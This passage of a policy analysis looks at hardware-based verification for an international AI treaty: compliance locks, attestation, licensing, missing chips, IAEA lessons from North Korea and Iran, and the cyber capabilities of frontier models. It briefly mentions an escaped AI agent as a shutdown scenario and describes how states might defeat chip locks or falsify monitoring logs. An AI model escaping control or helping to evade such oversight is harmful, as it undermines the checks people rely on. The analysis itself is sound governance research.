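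Locked chips would slow the race after a breach if both sides had to unlock them at the same pace. They would create a serious problem if one state had secretly found a way around the lock, because it could start racing while its rival's chips were still restricted. Even after detecting the breach, the rival might need months to unlock its own chips, and the violator could refuse to sign an update that would unlock them.

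| | Detection only | Lock that one side has secretly defeated |
|---|---|---|
| P(W\|D) | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| P(doom) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Value of defecting, if winning is worth 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.22 |

With these illustrative figures, defection is unattractive when chips only detect violations, even though that race looks worse only in its risk of catastrophe. Defection is attractive to a state that has defeated the lock. Until a state does so, neither side can defect on its locked chips, so the lock is more stable than detection. But neither side can be sure that the other hasn't already defeated it. Aarne and Petrie think this fear alone could lead important states to reject an agreement based on locks.

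The parties could give the remaining members a way to unlock their chips after a proven breach. With three blocs, for example, the signatures of any two might be enough. This would let them respond faster, but two blocs could also falsely accuse the third and free themselves. It would also bring back the problem of ready chips, since everyone's hardware could become unrestricted at once.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, provided it could address the risks that led to the agreement. Their main reason is that a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

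They make an exception for brief breaches that could cause catastrophic damage or give a state a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. Detection would then come too late, and a lock would be more stable. They estimate that if verification were almost immediate, such a breach might have to finish within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

### What happens if losing is better than catastrophe

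In the model, defeat by a rival state is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is probably unrealistic, since most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing is less bad than a catastrophe, racing has a smaller downside and defection becomes more tempting.

If losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.5, the value of defecting in the main example becomes 0.9 × [1.5 × P(W|D) + 0.5 × (1 − P(W|D))], which is below 1 only if P(W|D) is below about 0.61.

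| Value of winning | P(doom) | Threshold for P(W\|D) if losing is worth 0 | Threshold if losing is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The correction matters most when the risk of catastrophe is low. If a head start again adds five percentage points a month, the time available in the main example falls from 4.8 months to 2.2. That makes fast detection more important and strengthens the case against a lock that one side can secretly defeat.

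A second consequence partly favours secure boot. If losing the race is worth nothing to the other side, it has nothing to lose by joining after a breach, but if it considers losing better than catastrophe, it might prefer to give in.

For example, suppose a race between both sides has a 60% chance of catastrophe, but a programme by the violator alone has a 30% chance. Suppose also that the violator would win 70% of the two-sided races that avoid catastrophe. The rival would get 0.32 by responding (0.4 × (1.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7)) and 0.35 by giving in (0.7 × 0.5). A violator who expected its rival to give in would value defection at 1.05 (0.7 × 1.5), so it would gain by breaking the agreement. If the rival were certain to respond, defection would be worth only 0.48 to the violator.

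Gan finds a similar effect. When an immediate race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the full scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breach, so monitoring cannot deter breaches, however good it is. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. A very high risk of catastrophe can therefore undermine a detection-based agreement, although in Aarne and Petrie's model it always strengthens one. A working lock does not depend on this threat, which is an advantage if governments believe a race would probably end in disaster.

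### Small breaches and collapse without a breach

Aarne and Petrie's model also assumes that any detected breach ends the agreement. In practice, violations range from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre.

Ending the agreement over a small breach would hurt the state that ended it. In the main example, a race between equals is worth 0.675 to each side, compared with 1 for the agreement, so a state that started a race over ten altered chips would lose about a third of the agreement's value. Its rival would know this and might not take a threat to end the agreement seriously. The parties therefore need smaller penalties for smaller violations, as well as the gradual steps for ambiguous evidence.

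Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover if the violator had not gained too large a lead. Rebuilding trust would still be hard, because the discovery of one secret data centre would make other parties wonder whether there were more. The violator might have to accept more intrusive inspections for a time. Locks make small breaches harder to interpret, because an operator who has unlocked ten chips has gained almost no computing power but may have tested a method that works on every chip in the country.

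An agreement could also collapse even if both sides comply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race model in which verification stabilises the early stages of AI development. Near the end, however, a lagging state can learn from accurate monitoring that its rival is about to reach a decisive capability, and may then deploy its own system before it is safe. The proposed remedy is to share the benefits of success, so that finishing second is not a total loss.

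Better monitoring chips would not prevent this kind of collapse, because the evidence that causes it is correct. A lock could prevent it by keeping both sides away from the threshold, but only if both trusted it to hold.

### Whether decisive action could now take hours

Cyberattacks are the most obvious way to do great damage within hours, and AI systems have become much better at them since April 2025. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended simulated network, called Zero Energy, in every completed run, without human help and even though the designers had not deliberately left a way in.

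The stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At the median price, 10,000 similar attempts would cost about $1.7 million, which any major state could afford.

Routine attestation would do little against such an attack. If a verifier checked a chip at random times, once every 36 hours on average, the chance of a check during those 15.4 hours would be only about 35%. That check would probably find approved firmware, because an attacker using a permitted model does not need to alter it.

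The tests do not show that a state could defeat a rival in a day. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the model's safeguards, although a state attacking a rival would presumably do the same with its own models.

Results on real products are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier of the two models solved 39% of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

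In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A week later, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for every organisation.

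Aarne and Petrie's exception covers both catastrophic damage and decisive advantage. Given the new evidence, it is no longer safe to rule out a state doing severe damage within a day or two, for example by attacking many hospitals and power companies at once. Gaining a decisive advantage would be much harder, because the attacker would have to disable its rival's ability to retaliate, probably including its nuclear forces, and keep it disabled. None of these tests measured anything close to that, so Aarne and Petrie's judgement about decisive advantage still looks reasonable.

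Fast attacks are a weak argument for locking AI chips, even if such attacks are now more plausible. An attack that costs $168 uses far too little computing to trigger a limit on large training runs. A lock could stop a state from training a more dangerous model, but training usually takes months, which leaves time to detect it. Once the model exists, controlling who can use it and strengthening the networks it might attack would do more than a lock.

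The same capabilities could also help a state break the locks. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has that rating and that the AI Security Institute said its results supported the rating. A state with such a model could search the lock's firmware for a flaw that would unlock every chip at once, and the search might take weeks instead of the years a team of specialists would have needed.

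An operator could also search for a flaw in monitoring devices that only report, and use it to falsify the logs. But the verifier could still compare those logs with power meter readings and other evidence, and its own chips would remain unrestricted, so it could use them to respond.

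## When the host state stops complying

A host state might stop complying by secretly altering some of its chips, refusing to answer attestation requests, reporting chips as lost, or openly leaving the treaty and keeping the hardware.

What happens after the host state stops complying depends on whether the chips have secure boot alone, measured boot alone, or a compliance lock inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. In the examples below, the chips with a compliance lock also have secure boot and need a new operating licence every 30 days.

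### Quietly altering some chips

Suppose an operator with 20,000 AI chips wants to alter 1,000 of them so that the altered chips can join a forbidden training run without recording it.

With secure boot alone, the operator has to find a flaw in the signature check or physically modify each chip to run altered firmware. An operator who succeeds is then fairly safe from detection, because the chips send no reports that could expose the change. With measured boot alone, the altered firmware runs at once, but each chip's next attestation contains the wrong hash. The operator would have to extract 1,000 signing keys to hide that.

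The operator would probably ruin some locked chips while learning to open their enclosures, and the verifier might see only an unusual number of hardware failures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that operators send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, where inspectors could look for signs of tampering. They also suggest that each device log when it is switched on and off, and that the operator explain the gaps. If altering a chip meant switching it off for a day, an operator who altered 1,000 chips would have 1,000 missing days to explain.

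A state could also try to introduce altered devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing about one in 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 altered devices entered production, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For 3,000 altered devices, it would be 95%. The factory would also assign devices to customers at random, so the state could not arrange to buy the altered batch.

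Measured boot lets the verifier investigate these chips as it would any other mismatch, whereas with secure boot alone it would first need a tip from an informant or a lucky inspection to know where to look.

### Refusing to attest

A host state can stop complying by telling its data centres not to answer attestation requests. If the chips have only secure boot, they produce no attestations, so the equivalent step is to turn inspectors away. The chips would still reject unapproved firmware, but approved firmware might allow a forbidden training run.

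With measured boot alone, the verifier knows what each chip was running when it last answered. From then on, the operator can load anything.

The state gains less from withholding reports if its chips are locked. If the licence issuers require an attestation before they sign a licence, every chip stops by 31 May. Chips that enforce the rules through automatic checks go on blocking forbidden workloads whether or not anyone receives their reports.

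A partial refusal is harder to judge. If 2,000 of the 20,000 chips stopped responding, the other 90% would still look compliant. But 2,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second could complete 10²⁴ operations in under six days. North Korea did something similar in 1993 when it let inspectors maintain their cameras and seals but do little else. By December the head of the IAEA had reported that such limited checks could no longer give meaningful assurance about even the declared plants.

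### Why a refusal is evidence

A complying state can easily provide attestation, because a chip needs only moments to sign a few hashes, and the hashes do not reveal the host's models or code. A compliant state that refuses therefore gives up an easy way to clear itself, while a violator has good reason to refuse.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance that the host is violating the treaty at 5%, and expects a violator to refuse 60% of the time.

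| Chance that a compliant state would refuse | Probability of a violation after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 40% | 7% |

In peacetime, with working equipment and clear rules, the first row may be realistic. In a war or severe crisis, the last row may be more realistic. A compliant government might cut off reports because it feared an enemy would use them to choose targets, or because it wanted something in return for restoring them. It might also consider the request illegal. Aarne and Petrie count the ability to refuse an illegal demand as a protection against abuse.

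Iran and Western governments explain Iran's refusal to admit IAEA inspectors differently. Iran has kept inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. At a meeting of the agency's board in November 2026, four Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, Press TV, Iranian state media, 2026). The bombing gives Iran a reason to refuse even if it has nothing to hide, so the refusal is weaker evidence of concealment than it would have been before the attack.

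Even a suspicious refusal reveals little about the size or type of violation. A state might be hiding a frontier training run or something merely embarrassing.

A treaty can respond to a refusal without treating it as proof of guilt. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea, after its measurements had suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused. On 1 April the agency's board found the country in non-compliance. It separately found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone to weapons, which required no evidence of a bomb programme.

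An AI treaty could have a similar category for chips whose use nobody can verify. The response could be proportionate. If 2,000 chips stopped reporting, for example, the other parties might be allowed to withdraw 2,000 of their own from monitoring until the reports resumed.

### The missing chips problem

A government that wants to avoid an open refusal can move chips to a secret data centre and report them as stolen or lost. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". Such a report is plausible because chips sometimes do go missing.

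Suppose a state with a million chips genuinely loses 1,000 a year. If it hid another 200 and reported 1,200 lost, the verifier might accept the figure, because a single stolen shipment could account for the difference. After five years the state would have 1,000 hidden chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days. If genuine losses were only 100 a year, hiding 200 more would triple the reported total. Aarne and Petrie note that reducing genuine losses would therefore solve much of the problem.

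*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from detected smuggling. Still, a treaty signed today would start with a large stock of chips whose owners and locations nobody could establish.

Frequent location checks would at least limit how long a loss could go unnoticed. One method measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. A reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is no more than 150 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, whose team compared this method with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections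 did not find more diverted chips per dollar than this method in any scenario. However, a chip in a secret data centre would not reply, so the check can show that a chip is missing but not where it is.

Neither secure boot nor measured boot is enough on its own once the host state stops complying. A missing chip with secure boot keeps running approved firmware, but that firmware may allow any workload. A missing chip with measured boot can run any software, and inspectors can't see its record of what it loaded.

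#### Refusing licences to lost chips

Operating licences could restore confidence. The host state would report the serial numbers of the missing chips, and the issuers would stop signing licences for those chips. The chips would stop working within 30 days, when their last valid licences ran out, so it would no longer matter much whether thieves had taken them or the government had hidden them.

Aarne and Petrie specify that the refusal must be verifiable, meaning the other parties can confirm that nobody is still licensing the chips. This conflicts with their suggestion that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, because a major state with its own issuing key could report 1,000 chips as lost and then secretly license them itself.

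The parties could close this gap by monitoring the issuers, as the verifier would in the host-run licensing scheme from Baker and colleagues. They could then spot a licence issued for a chip on the missing list. Aarne and Petrie's idea of numbering every signature could also help, since a secret licence would leave a number missing from the sequence.

The lock also has to resist tampering when inspectors cannot check the chips. A state with hidden chips could spend years trying to open their enclosures without an inspector seeing the damage. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early enclosures to withstand such unlimited access. Refusing licences therefore restores confidence mainly when few chips are missing or each one is expensive to open.

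### Leaving with the hardware in hand

A state that openly leaves the treaty no longer has to hide anything. Its chips that have only secure boot keep working. The state may eventually have trouble getting signed updates, but that could take months or years to matter.

Chips with measured boot alone also keep working, and their owner can load any firmware, but the verifier has a recent inventory. If the last attestations came from 50,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, the other parties would know the state could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. They could plan their response around that figure.

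Locked chips stop working within 30 days if nobody renews their licences, unless the host state can break the locks. Aarne and Petrie point out that the state could also leave the treaty gradually by making new chips without locks, which would give the other states time to react. They suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips on its own. In April 2025 they noted that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for such chips.

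| Conduct | Secure boot alone | Measured boot alone | Compliance-locked, tamper-responsive chip | What the verifier could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering some chips | Rejects altered firmware, but sends no warning if the check fails | Runs altered firmware and reports the wrong hash | Rejects altered firmware and disables itself if opened | Ask for the firmware file and inspect a random sample |
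| Refusing to attest | Has no attestations to refuse | Runs anything, but the verifier knows when the silence began | Stops when its licence expires, or keeps blocking forbidden work | Request readings on site, then declare that it cannot verify compliance |
| Reporting chips as lost | Keeps working | Keeps working unseen | Stops when its licence expires | Refuse new licences and search for the chips |
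| Leaving openly | Keeps working | Keeps working, but leaves the verifier a recent inventory | Stops until the state breaks the lock | Lift its own restrictions and stop supplying chips |

### North Korea, 2002 to 2003

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon. In return it was to receive two modern power reactors and, until they were ready, heavy fuel oil. IAEA inspectors used seals and cameras to confirm that the plants stayed shut.

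In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The group that supplied the oil suspended deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea replied that it would lift the freeze because the oil had stopped.

North Korea began cutting seals on 21 December 2002 (IAEA, 2002). Within days it had removed the seals on a pond holding some 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium (IAEA, 2002). The IAEA later recounted that inspectors watched officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on the 31st. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. The IAEA's board reported the case to the UN Security Council on 12 February, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal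 From the NPT*.

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors later returned for a time, but the country cut off their access again in 2009. In April 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi estimated that it had a few dozen warheads (Euronews, 2026). The agency now follows the programme through satellite images and public information, according to Exchange Monitor (2026).

#### What a lock would have changed

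The tamper-evident seals served their purpose, since the IAEA knew about the breach almost immediately. A lock on the reactor might have delayed its restart. But North Korea expected to need one to two months anyway, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, and its engineers could have worked on the lock openly.

More time would probably not have changed the outcome. The board took 53 days from the first broken seals to report to the Security Council, but almost four years passed before the first nuclear test. Other governments did not find a response that worked in that time.

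A foreign lock would also have changed the bargain. North Korea's ability to restart the reactor protected it in case the United States stopped delivering its side of the agreement. If Washington had controlled the lock, it could have stopped the oil shipments while the plants stayed shut. A state that accepted locked chips in return for chip technology or shared AI benefits would face the same risk.

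#### What the lost record cost

The departing inspectors took home the broken seals and the recordings from 15 cameras, so the record up to that point survived. But in May 1994 North Korea had unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that permanently prevented inspectors from working out the reactor's history, and so whether the country had diverted plutonium in earlier years. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that checking North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years. It was never able to do the check, and says it has "never had the complete picture".

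The verifier should keep its own copy of every signed record outside the host state. Copying only the hashes would be less useful if the host withdrew from the treaty, because the host would still hold the data needed to interpret them.

### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Iran restricted monitoring gradually over several years. In February 2021 the IAEA lost access to data it needed for monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal, including data on the production of centrifuge parts. But its cameras kept recording, and the agency hoped to review the recordings if Iran returned to the deal.

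On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material found at three undeclared sites. Iran switched off two monitoring devices that day. The next day IAEA head Rafael Grossi announced that Iran had begun removing 27 cameras (Gambrell 2022, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*).

Grossi said Iran had three to four weeks to restore the monitoring before the gap became a "fatal blow" to the deal (World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*). He warned that without the cameras, Iran could build new centrifuges and move them to unknown locations. The IAEA (2022) had already concluded that it could never fully reconstruct the record of Iran's production of two important centrifuge parts since February 2021. With the recordings, it could at least have checked whether Iran's later declarations were consistent.

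The gaps became much larger after the attacks of June 2025. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

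By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In the three months before the November 2026 board meeting, the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power plant. Murphy reports that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for.

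A lock would have done little about most of this. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so it could have built new ones without locks, just as a country with its own chip factories could build AI chips without them. A lock on a bombed enrichment plant also wouldn't show where the uranium went. The other governments most lack a record of what happened, and Iran would now find it hard to prove its innocence even if it had diverted nothing.

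The period before June 2022 suggests a useful rule for monitoring chips. If a host state in a dispute withheld its reports but left the devices running and storing signed records, a treaty could treat this as a much smaller breach than switching them off. If the dispute ended three months later, the verifier could still check the whole period. The treaty would need a deadline for releasing the records, because a violator could promise to release them later and then destroy them.

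### The host state's fear of coercion and sabotage

For the host state, a chip that others can shut down is a danger even if the host never breaks the treaty. A rival could threaten to shut down the host's data centres during an unrelated dispute over trade or territory. A hacker or a hostile intelligence agency might also trigger the shutdown.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely.

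Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have kill switches either, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, but the security argument does not depend on that interest.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door with its announcement. The dispute still matters for a treaty because suspicion alone put the chip's future in China in doubt. China had no easy way to check the denial, since much of the H20's firmware is secret. A treaty that openly required a shutdown function would confirm the regulator's fear, though China could at least negotiate who controlled the function.

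American politicians have since proposed kill switches for AI systems in their own country. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), CSET's analysis of these proposals, explains that a shutdown can act at many levels, from a single internet address or chip to an entire data centre. Whoever has technical control of the switch may not own the system, and some proposals would let government officials order a shutdown.

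Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. They advise officials to ask where an incident comes from, what would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to confirm that it worked. Their examples are emergencies such as an escaped AI agent, rather than conflicts between states. A treaty makes each of those questions harder. The verifier may not know which chips are involved, so it might have to stop a whole data centre. The host may also dispute that there was a violation.

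#### Whether the proposed safeguards answer the fear

The usual safeguard is to require several parties to agree before anyone can shut down a chip. Under Aarne and Petrie's rule, one major state's signature is enough to license a chip, so a state with its own issuing key could always license its own chips. No rival could coerce it by withholding a licence, but the licences would restrain only states without a key.

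Requiring more signatures brings back the danger that several states will act together against one. If the chips needed two signatures out of four, three states could stop the fourth's chips. China might fear this in an arrangement with the United States and two of its allies.

Multi-party approval also covers only authorised shutdowns. A saboteur would instead look for a flaw in the lock or attack the computers that issue licences. The tamper response is another possible target because it can destroy the chip. Someone who could feed false readings to the sensors in 20,000 enclosures might permanently disable $600 million worth of chips, at $30,000 each.

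Rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and both processors would run the same checks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the device lock down if their results differ. Neither bloc could then secretly change the result, but either could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc build the hardware that governs the other's chips. They think this could work for enclosures but probably not for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other's chips.

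Giving the monitoring device no power to stop the AI chips removes the most direct means of coercing the host. If the firmware is open source, the host could use measured boot to confirm that the device loaded code with no shutdown function. A hidden circuit might still stop the chips in response to a secret signal, so the host would also want to block all incoming connections. This would protect it against a remote kill command, but not against an expiring licence, which stops the chip when no renewal message arrives.
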